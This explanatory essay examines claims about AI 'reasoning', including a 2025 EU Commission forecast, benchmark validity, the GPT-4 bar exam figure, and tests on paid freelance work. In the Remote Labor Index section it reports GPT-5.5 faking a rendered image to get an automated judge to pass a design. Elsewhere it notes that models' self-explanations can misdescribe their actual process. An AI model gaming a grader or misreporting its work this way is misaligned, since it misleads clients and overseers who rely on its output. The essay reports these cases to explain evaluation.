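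Walter Quattrociocchi, one of the researchers, draws a much stronger conclusion in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*. He asks readers to imagine a doctor who has never met a patient but has read millions of medical reports and learned how a diagnosis usually sounds. People judge a headline by comparing it with what they know, considering the source and asking whether the events make sense. He writes that models can't do this, and that they can't form or revise beliefs, check their output against the world, or tell a reliable claim from an unreliable one except by analogy with earlier text.

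His warning that smooth writing isn't evidence of insight is well supported, but the experiments don't establish the rest of his argument. Loru and colleagues wrote only that models "may rely on" associations between words. The reasons the models gave for their ratings are weak evidence of how they produced them, because such explanations often don't reflect the actual process. Steyvers and colleagues found that a model's own probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well. In an earlier version of their paper, Loru and colleagues gave two models a search engine and a tool for reading web pages, and each model ran a web search on about a fifth of the 71 sites tested. The experiment was small, and looking something up doesn't guarantee good judgement, but it does let a model check a claim against an outside source.

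### Names that assume the answer

The words that researchers and companies use can encourage the same mistake. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers gave parts of their programs hopeful names, which he called "wishful mnemonics". In a passage quoted in Quanta Magazine, he wrote that a researcher who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, beginning with himself. He advised researchers to call the loop G0034 instead and see whether they could convince anyone that G0034 carried out some part of understanding.

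"Reasoning model" and "thinking" are names of this kind. "The model thought for ten minutes before answering" seems to describe careful deliberation. McDermott's test replaces the name with a meaningless symbol, giving a sentence like "The model produced 20,000 G0034 tokens before answering." A reader of that sentence would want experimental evidence of what the tokens contributed before drawing any conclusion. Some experiments on chains of thought can be read as attempts to find out how far the tokens do what the word "thinking" implies.

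McDermott objected to assuming that a program has an ability, but he didn't claim that programs could never have it. His phrase "until proven innocent" allows for evidence that a program's name is accurate. Belittling names should meet the same standard. Someone who calls a model "autocomplete" is also assuming a conclusion, and could equally be asked to describe what the model can and can't do while calling it by a neutral name such as G0034.

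Dropping every mental word would be awkward, and the Quanta essay proposes a compromise. People could talk about AI reasoning the way drivers talk about a car's horsepower, without imagining real horses. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because horsepower is an agreed unit that lets buyers compare engines, and reasoning has no such unit. A politician who says that machines will soon have as much reasoning ability as people is therefore making a claim that others can't yet check.

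### A forecast in a budget speech

Few cases of policymakers mistaking output for thought are well documented. The clearest began on 20 May 2025, when Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke at a conference on the EU's budget. She recalled that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and said the Commission now expected this to happen in 2026 (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025).

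Von der Leyen made the remark as an example while arguing for a more flexible EU budget. The EU had fixed 90 per cent of its spending in advance, using plans from 2019 and 2020, and she mentioned AI alongside floods and heatwaves as a reason to leave more room for surprises. In her next sentence she said that it was impossible to know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget period. That uncertainty supports a flexible budget without any forecast about human reasoning.

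The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the Commission what the forecast was based on. Combs (2025), in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, reports that the Commission eventually supplied its sources after a freedom of information request. The sources were statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose companies all profit when governments and investors expect rapid progress.

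On 10 November 2025 the group published an open letter to von der Leyen from 73 scientists, a number reported by MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). The blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces a long extract. The letter calls the forecast "unscientific and inaccurate", describes the three executives' statements as marketing, and warns that repeating them damages Europe's reputation as a source of scientific knowledge and feeds a speculative bubble. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, the signatories made three demands:

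- that von der Leyen retract the statement;
- that the Commission carefully evaluate companies' marketing claims about AI;
- that it seek impartial scientific evidence.

A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested and that plans should allow for different scenarios. The spokesperson said it was not predicting human-level AI the next year. This is more cautious than the claim in the speech. In the remarks RTÉ reports, the spokesperson did not withdraw the original statement or give scientific evidence for it.

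The Commission could make this reply partly because "approach" is so vague. A system can approach human reasoning for decades without reaching it. But many people who repeated the remark made it stronger, so some of the later argument was about a prediction von der Leyen hadn't made. MLex's summary and a column on the Irish technology site TechCentral.ie both have her claiming that AI would *reach* human-level reasoning, and the column also scoffs at the idea of superintelligent AI. Combs describes the statement as one about superintelligence, a word that doesn't appear in the speech.

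### Who was right about 2026?

Neither side said how to measure "human reasoning", so events can't settle the dispute. They can only show how well each side's claim holds up under different measures.

If human reasoning means solving hard mathematical problems, the forecast was very accurate. In May 2026 OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture without human help, and in November Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. If it means being dependable on things people find easy, AI was close but not yet there, since the five best models tested in *Humanity's First Exam* still failed about one in seven families of easy questions. If it means drawing conclusions in Boghossian's sense, for reasons the thinker is answerable for, no test result from 2026 could show that the forecast was right.

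The scientists' complaint that the Commission had poor evidence is still valid. A forecast can come true even if the person who made it had no good reason to believe it, for example because they relied on a company's advertising.

The letter was less careful when it called the forecast inaccurate. In November 2025 the year in question hadn't begun, and neither the signatories nor von der Leyen had a yardstick for judging it. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* reports that the signatories stressed that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. That goes too far, because by then o3 had done far better than earlier models on Chollet's puzzles, and reasoning models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. There was also evidence against the predictions, such as Apple's experiments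 with puzzles. The Commission could have cited some of this research and explained how uncertain it was.

The letter also objects that the executives' claims rest on profit and ideology instead of "empirical evidence and formal proof". But forecasts can't be formally proved, and a motive to exaggerate is a reason to check a claim, not evidence that it is false. People who run AI companies are biased, but they also see systems before the public does. Independent experts would have been a better source, though they can be wrong too. Tao knew a good deal about AI, yet in October 2026, about five weeks before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, he thought the problem was beyond AI.

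A more useful forecast would have named something people could observe. For example, von der Leyen could have correctly predicted that within a year or so an AI system would settle a mathematical problem that specialists had been stuck on for decades.

### Did the remark affect policy?

In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025), two critics of the statement argue that such thinking has consequences. They wrote a week after the letter appeared, when more than 200 scientists and scholars had signed it. Shrishak and Birhane point to the Commission's expectation, in its AI Continent plan, that the next generation of models will bring a leap towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. They also criticise the Commission's "AI first" policy, which says organisations should consider AI as a possible solution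 whenever they make strategic decisions.

Some of the resource demands they list are large. The EU aims to triple its data-centre capacity in five to seven years, and data centres already used 22 per cent of Ireland's electricity in 2024. Others are small, such as about €7 million over three years for GPT@EC, the Commission's text-generating tool.

None of this shows that the remark changed a decision. The Commission had published the AI Continent plan in April 2025, a month before the speech. The same belief may have motivated both the plan and the remark, and PISM's *A Br(AI)ghter Future for the EU?* (2026), an analysis from a Polish policy institute, also describes the EU's strategy as focused on computing infrastructure and the pursuit of AGI. But a government might want more data centres just because businesses find AI useful. Whether the investment makes sense depends much less on whether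 the systems think than on what they will do, how many people will use them and how much electricity they need.

Shrishak and Birhane give one other example, Karsten Wildberger, Germany's minister for digitalisation, who said that machines had now overtaken people in intelligence, the thing that used to set people apart. Like von der Leyen, he offered no evidence and no measure of intelligence. His claim could be trivial or astonishing depending on what he meant, since even a calculator surpasses people at arithmetic, which used to require intelligence.

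Officials may also put too much trust in generated text. RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* reports that the same Irish campaign group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, after finding that the Commission had answered a request for documents with at least one link generated by ChatGPT. A link is easy to check, and one generated by ChatGPT isn't necessarily wrong. A generated summary of a long report is riskier because it may read well but leave out the finding that matters most.

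### The opposite error

The training task doesn't settle what a system can do, so it is also a mistake to conclude that a system which only predicts words can't do anything of consequence. The mistake is easy to make for people who have noticed that a good essay doesn't prove understanding. They assume the system understands nothing and take that as proof that it has no real capabilities.

Clear examples from officials are hard to find, perhaps because politicians seldom give speeches about technologies they consider unimportant. Academics and commentators have provided closer examples. *Open Letter* (2025), a June 2025 appeal to Dutch universities, opposed the spread of "so-called 'AI' technologies" and denied that they have the capacities their makers advertise. It also raised concerns about students' use of AI and universities' financial ties to AI companies, and those concerns would remain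 even if the technology worked very well.

*Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs* shows how easily an argument can move from what "think" means to what models can do. Under the heading "LLMs Cannot Think", it argues that models think only if we stretch the word to cover whatever they produce, which is a reasonable position on the word's meaning. But it also warns of an illusion that models "can do things that they cannot". A definition of "think" can't settle that second claim, which is about performance and has to be tested by giving models tasks such as translating a contract or finding a flaw in a program.

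In his Scientific American article, Quattrociocchi comes closest to inferring limits on what models can do from how they work. He calls them extraordinarily powerful tools for drafting, summarising, recombining and exploring ideas, and wants people to supervise them. But he also describes them as "engines of linguistic automation, not engines of understanding", and a reader who judged their effects by that description might expect little more than better or worse documents. The article appeared in the magazine's May 2026 issue, and OpenAI announced its disproof of Erdős's conjecture that same month.

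By then language models were doing much more than drafting documents. According to Quanta Magazine, AI agents had transformed software engineering since the autumn of 2025. Google DeepMind and Tao had also used AI on 67 mathematical problems, matching or improving on the known solutions.

Coding agents are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model can't check its output against anything outside the text. An agent runs the program it has written and, if the program fails, reads the error message and changes the code. Quattrociocchi could reply that the surrounding software does the checking and the model only continues the text. That distinction may matter philosophically, but it doesn't change the result for a company that uses the program.

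The sceptics' arguments about understanding may all be correct and still be a poor guide to what a model can do or how much harm it could cause. A virus doesn't understand the cells it infects, but people still need vaccines. However, success at programming doesn't show that people should trust the same models to judge a news story or give medical advice. A programmer finds out at once when a program doesn't run, but a patient who follows bad advice may not find out for years.

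### Rules about what a system can do

Lawmakers can avoid much of this dispute by writing rules about abilities and uses, as the EU AI Act does in several places.

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of different tasks. Extra duties apply to models with "systemic risk", mainly those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Their makers must test them, including by simulating attacks and misuse. They must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. These duties apply whether or not anyone has established that a model reasons or understands. For example, the ability to break into company networks could bring a model under these duties, whatever process lay behind it.

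Because abilities are hard to measure in advance, the Act also uses computing power as a stand-in. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, though the maker can argue that it doesn't. Better training methods can produce a more capable model with fewer calculations, so a model below the threshold may be more dangerous than an older one above it. The Commission can therefore also designate a model on other grounds, including its results on tests.

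Enforcement doesn't depend on a theory of thought either. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission could now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Other parts of the Act depend on what people use a system for. Software that ranks job applicants or assesses whether someone should get a loan counts as high-risk, but the model behind it may face few duties when used to suggest recipes. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. When they take effect, the people who oversee such systems will need to be aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Act also requires developers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious. Both provisions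 address the habit of reading fluent text as a sign of expertise, but research on linguistic pareidolia suggests that telling people may not be enough to prevent this.

Whether a system counts as AI under the Act depends partly on how it works. It has to "infer" from its input how to produce its output, which excludes programs that only follow rules people have written. An ordinary spam filter can meet this standard, which is much lower than those of the philosophers.

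How a model reached its answer matters much more when someone has to justify a decision than when regulators write a rule about capabilities. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems and significantly affect them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If a bank refuses a loan after consulting a language model, it could ask the model for its reasons and get a clear, well-written paragraph. That paragraph might describe a process that never took place, as Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 did. An applicant who wants to challenge the refusal needs to know what actually counted against them.

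## How should a model's capabilities be judged?

Human reasoning is hard to measure, as the dispute over von der Leyen's forecast showed. Psychologists face the same difficulty with intelligence and personality, which they can't observe directly. They have to pick something they can observe, such as answers to a set of questions, and then show that it reflects what they want to measure. A test has high construct validity if it measures what its makers say it measures.

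AI researchers mostly judge a model's capabilities with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into the ability under test, the task that stands in for it, and the score. In GSM8K, a popular benchmark, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is school arithmetic word problems, and the score is the share of final answers that are correct. A model might reason correctly but get the wrong answer because of a multiplication error, so GSM8K's makers gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but say that readers need more help to draw conclusions from it about logical reasoning in general.

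Psychologists check construct validity by asking, among other things:

- whether the tasks cover all the important parts of the ability (content validity);
- whether they resemble the situations in which people will rely on it (ecological validity);
- whether scores predict later performance (predictive validity);
- whether scores agree closely with other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and less closely with tests of different abilities (discriminant validity).

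A new reasoning benchmark is probably measuring knowledge if models' scores on it correlate strongly with their scores on a general knowledge quiz but only weakly with their scores on other reasoning benchmarks. This check is hard to apply to language models because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so even unrelated abilities can improve together.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

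Andrew Bean, of the University of Oxford, led a team of 29 experts who reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area. The team found that:

- about 78 per cent defined the ability they set out to test, but nearly half of those definitions were contested;
- fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks;
- about 38 per cent took material from human exams or other existing sources;
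- only 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models;
- about 53 per cent gave evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability.

Human exam questions can give a misleading picture of a model's capabilities even if no model has seen them. People sit the AIME without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model could do well on it and still make mistakes when the numbers are awkward.

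Scores reported without a margin of error are also hard to compare. A model that answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly could easily have scored between 72 and 88 on another set of equally hard questions. If another model scores 83, that one test isn't enough to tell which model is better.

The review has limits. When two reviewers judged the same paper, they agreed only moderately, and the team didn't cover benchmarks that companies release without peer review. A benchmark can also be a good measure even if its makers never explain why. But the content of benchmarks can be flawed too, not just the papers about them. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in its October 2026 reviews, the research group Epoch AI verified one benchmark, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge four others.

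### When a score is too high or too low

A score can be too high because test questions leaked into the training data. Bean and colleagues point out that a popular benchmark can become less informative even without a leak, because developers keep the training methods that raise the score and drop the ones that don't. Over the years, their methods come to suit that benchmark in particular. Test makers can reduce these problems by keeping some questions secret or generating new ones. Models can still use shortcuts, so some researchers ask them to state the rule behind an answer as well as the answer.

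Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that researchers readily doubt that a language model's success shows competence, but seldom doubt that a failure shows a lack of it. A model can fail a task for other reasons, just as a nervous student can fail an exam despite knowing the subject.

A test can require a skill that has nothing to do with the ability it is meant to measure. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested models' grammar in two ways. They asked the models whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" was the better sentence, and they compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. The models often showed a better grasp of grammar in their probabilities than in their answers. Answering a question about grammar is a separate skill, and young children who already speak correctly lack it too.

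A model can also fail at a task it is capable of because it is given too little computation. In an experiment that Millière and Rathkopf describe, a model had to fill in the missing word or phrase in a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars and has to get larger jars because the ___ "were too big". The model could repeat its internal calculation before answering. After a few rounds it preferred "jars", but after more it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks", with no change to its weights. A strict limit on the length of an answer can similarly hide an ability.

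Parts of a model can also interfere with one another. Researchers trained a small network to add numbers as on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2. The network developed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier kept causing mistakes on new sums until further training removed those answers.

Blaming a model's failure on an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested can be useful, but it could also excuse any failure. For example, models had done well on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", where the answer is MNQ. When Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell put the alphabet in a different order, the models did worse. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the new version required counting along the alphabet, which models do badly without software, so the results didn't show a poor grasp of analogy. People have to keep count too, though they can look back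 at the new alphabet. Researchers can settle such a dispute by removing the suspected obstacle, for example by numbering the letters. If the model then succeeds, counting was the problem, but if it still fails, its defenders need a better explanation.

Millière and Rathkopf also warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", which is dismissing a model's success merely because its method isn't a human one. On their view, a model can add if it uses a general method, even an unfamiliar one, but not if it looks up memorised sums. Claude's odd way of adding 36 and 59 therefore doesn't count against its ability to add unless the method fails on other sums.

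### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had scored around the top 10 per cent on a simulated version of the bar exam, the test US lawyers take to qualify. News outlets and legal scholars repeated the figure. Martínez (2024) tried to find out where the figure came from in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*.

The exam's organisers don't publish percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for its figure. The best match Martínez found for it was a chart from the February sitting of the exam in Illinois. Most people who sit it in February have already failed in July. In February 2021, for example, Illinois had 426 repeat candidates and 284 new ones. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, while the median candidate scored about 264 in February and about 282 in July.

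Martínez compared GPT-4 with other groups. A percentile of 68 means that GPT-4 did better than about 68 per cent of the group.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates that assume scores follow a bell curve. The paper's summary gives a slightly higher figure for GPT-4 among those who passed, at about the 48th percentile. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who first worked out GPT-4's percentile rejected this conclusion. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice part and got the same score as they did, but questioned how they had graded the essays.

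Every row describes the same exam, which GPT-4 passed regardless of the group it is compared with. The right comparison depends on the question. The last row is the most relevant to whether GPT-4 could replace a lawyer, because it excludes people who failed the exam and so can't practise. The gap between multiple choice and essays is also more informative than the overall figure, since writing is closer to what lawyers do.

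Even if GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, that would have been weak evidence of how well it could do legal work. The exam tests general principles rather than the law of any particular state, and its multiple-choice questions don't resemble what clients ask of lawyers. GPT-4 is now obsolete, but the same ambiguity arises whenever a company announces that a model outperformed some percentage of people.

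### Why one test can't support a general verdict

We can infer more from a person's good bar exam result than from a model's, because human abilities tend to go together in known patterns. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that AI systems don't follow these patterns. They may do far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, sometimes within the same subject. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this "strange intelligence", in contrast to the "familiar intelligence" of a typical person.

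They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. They conclude that nobody can rank all intelligent things on a single scale, because there are countless goals and environments and no neutral way to decide how much each should count. Suppose a model scores 90 on mathematics and 60 on everyday visual tasks, while a person scores 40 and 100. If both scores count equally, the model has the higher average, 75 to 70. If visual tasks count three times as much as mathematics, the person has the higher average, 85 to 67.5.

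One ridiculous mistake doesn't prove that a system is unintelligent. Researchers can make an image-recognition program give a photograph an absurd label by changing the photograph too slightly for people to notice. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that such programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people can't see, although critics had taken the errors as proof that the programs had never learned the concepts. People also fall for optical illusions, and we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence.

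One brilliant result does not prove that a system is generally intelligent. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests. People who score well may also have a wider set of abilities, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no reason to assume the same of a model.

Their argument works against general verdicts, but a failure can still refute a specific claim. If a car's software mistakes an altered stop sign for a speed limit, its makers can't defend it by saying its intelligence is strange. An overall ranking can also be useful without being neutral. An employer can give most weight to the tasks that matter in the job, and Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index to track progress.

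The unevenness of models' abilities may be getting harder to see. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges that Claude Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He writes that the remaining gaps are no longer about simple errors. If he is right, trick questions would be less useful for judging the newest models than they were for older ones, though *Humanity's First Exam* found that the best models were still not fully consistent on easy questions.

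### Testing models on real work

Models can be tested directly on paid work, which avoids guessing from exam scores how well they would do it. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for pay. They include designing a ring, animating an advertisement and drawing a floor plan. Half of the projects took a professional more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was about $630.

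The AI agent receives the client's instructions and files and produces the work the client asked for. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent, although models were already doing very well on exams. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent at a high-effort setting, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had scored 17.9 per cent. Within about a year, the 2.5 per cent no longer showed the limit of what agents could do.

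Better models may not account for all of the rise, because a score also depends on the tools, time and budget a model is given. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an earlier update on the index, describes tests in which agents had up to 24 hours for each project and more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. The testers made these changes so that a poor set-up wouldn't hide what the models could do.

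The same update shows why the judges have to be human. The testers built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched people's verdicts on older models. It then passed far too many projects from newer models, including 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's, when people had passed 6.3 per cent. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had made a crude 3D model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the finished room. Anyone who opened the 3D file could see that the picture was fake, but the automated judge couldn't use the design software well enough to check.

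The projects also support the idea of strange intelligence. Models were no less successful on projects that took people longer. They could finish some digital art in minutes, but couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

Tests on real work have their own problems with validity. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involved physical labour or dealing with other people, so the index can't show how many whole jobs AI could do. It also reveals little about why a model fails, since a bad ring design might result from weak reasoning, poor vision or clumsy use of the software. To find out whether a model has a particular ability, researchers still need narrow tests that isolate it.

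Epoch AI tested the models on work its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. They suggest that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do at work partly because benchmark makers prefer tasks that are easy to grade. A few weeks later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that these newer models also fell short of the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although they had the highest scores on Epoch's index.

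### Right answers or right reasons?

The Remote Labor Index evaluates only the work the client receives. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI also wants to judge models by what they can do. He told Quanta Magazine that the aim is to solve problems that matter and speed up scientific research. Melanie Mitchell wants models to reach the right answers for the right reasons, so that people can trust them on other questions too.

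AlphaFold seems to support Bubeck's view. Its workings are obscure, but biologists can compare the protein shapes it predicts with shapes they have measured in the laboratory. Mitchell, who gave this example herself, thinks that how much the process matters depends on the case.

How a model's capabilities should be judged depends partly on whether people can check its output. If the proof checker Lean accepts a proof of the intended theorem, the theorem is true even if the model found the proof by luck. It also matters how much harm is done if an output is tested and turns out to be wrong. A biologist who uses a predicted protein shape to choose which experiment to do first loses some time if the prediction is wrong, but a patient who takes the wrong drug may suffer harm that trying another drug can't undo.

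When nobody can check each output, a good record on earlier cases may be enough. Suppose a model makes mistakes in 1 per cent of cases. Its chance of getting through 300 random cases without a mistake is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If a model handles 300 cases without a mistake, its error rate is probably below 1 per cent, whatever process it uses. This estimate holds for future cases only if they come from the same population as the 300.

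A program that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays might learn to look for a small mark left in the corner by one hospital's scanner, because that hospital treats the sickest patients. The program would do well on new X-rays from the hospitals it learned from, so its record would look excellent, but it would fail when another hospital bought it. Someone who knew how the program reached its answers could have predicted this before any patient was harmed.

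Mitchell's argument is therefore strongest when outputs are hard to check and new cases may differ from the tested ones. But evidence about how a model reaches its answers is hard to get, because a chain of thought may not reflect the actual process and outsiders can't examine the weights of the leading models. Often the best substitute is to test the model on cases that differ in the ways that matter, such as X-rays from other hospitals. These tests measure only results, as Bubeck prefers, but they can reveal that a model was getting the right answers for the wrong reason.

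Knowing how a model reaches its answers can also help developers. Pradeep Dasigi of the Allen Institute for AI told Quanta Magazine that researchers may be leaving opportunities unexplored. If they take chains of thought too literally, they could overlook better ways to improve accuracy.

### A model passes a medical exam

Suppose a model takes a medical licensing exam with 200 multiple-choice questions and gets 180 right, well above the pass mark. This supports the claim that it can answer most questions of this kind, in this format. Stronger claims need more evidence:

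| Claim | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It didn't just remember the answers | Similar scores on questions that experts wrote after its training ended |
| It is reliable | Consistent answers when testers repeat and reword the questions, and a separate count of dangerous mistakes |
| It would help patients | A trial that compares patients' health with and without the model |
| Its explanations are sound | Changes in its advice and its reasons when testers change the important facts |

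The exam score is a poor measure of reliability because every question counts the same. A model loses one mark whether it forgets the name of a muscle or recommends a fatal dose. On a 200-question exam, a model with 20 harmless mistakes and a model with 20 lethal ones would both score 90 per cent.

Concluding from an exam score that a model can treat patients is a larger step. The person who writes an exam question selects the relevant facts and includes the right answer among the options. A real patient may forget to mention a medicine, describe a pain vaguely or have two illnesses at once, so a doctor has to work out what to ask. The exam doesn't test this, so it has low content and ecological validity as a measure of the ability to treat patients. Human doctors take similar exams, but they also have to train with patients under supervision, so we can rely on that experience as well as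 the score. A model that passes may have no such experience.

Testers can check a model's explanation by changing the fact it cites. Suppose a model advises against penicillin for a patient with a throat infection and gives the patient's penicillin allergy as the reason. Testers can remove the allergy from the description and ask again. If the model now recommends penicillin, the allergy probably did affect its advice. If it still advises against penicillin and gives a new reason, the original explanation may have been false, and a doctor should check whether the new one is any better.

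If a trial shows that patients do better with the model, that could be enough for a hospital deciding whether to use it, even if the model's explanations are often wrong. But a doctor who disagrees with the model about one unusual patient can't rely on the trial's average result, and has to judge whether the model's reasons apply to that patient.
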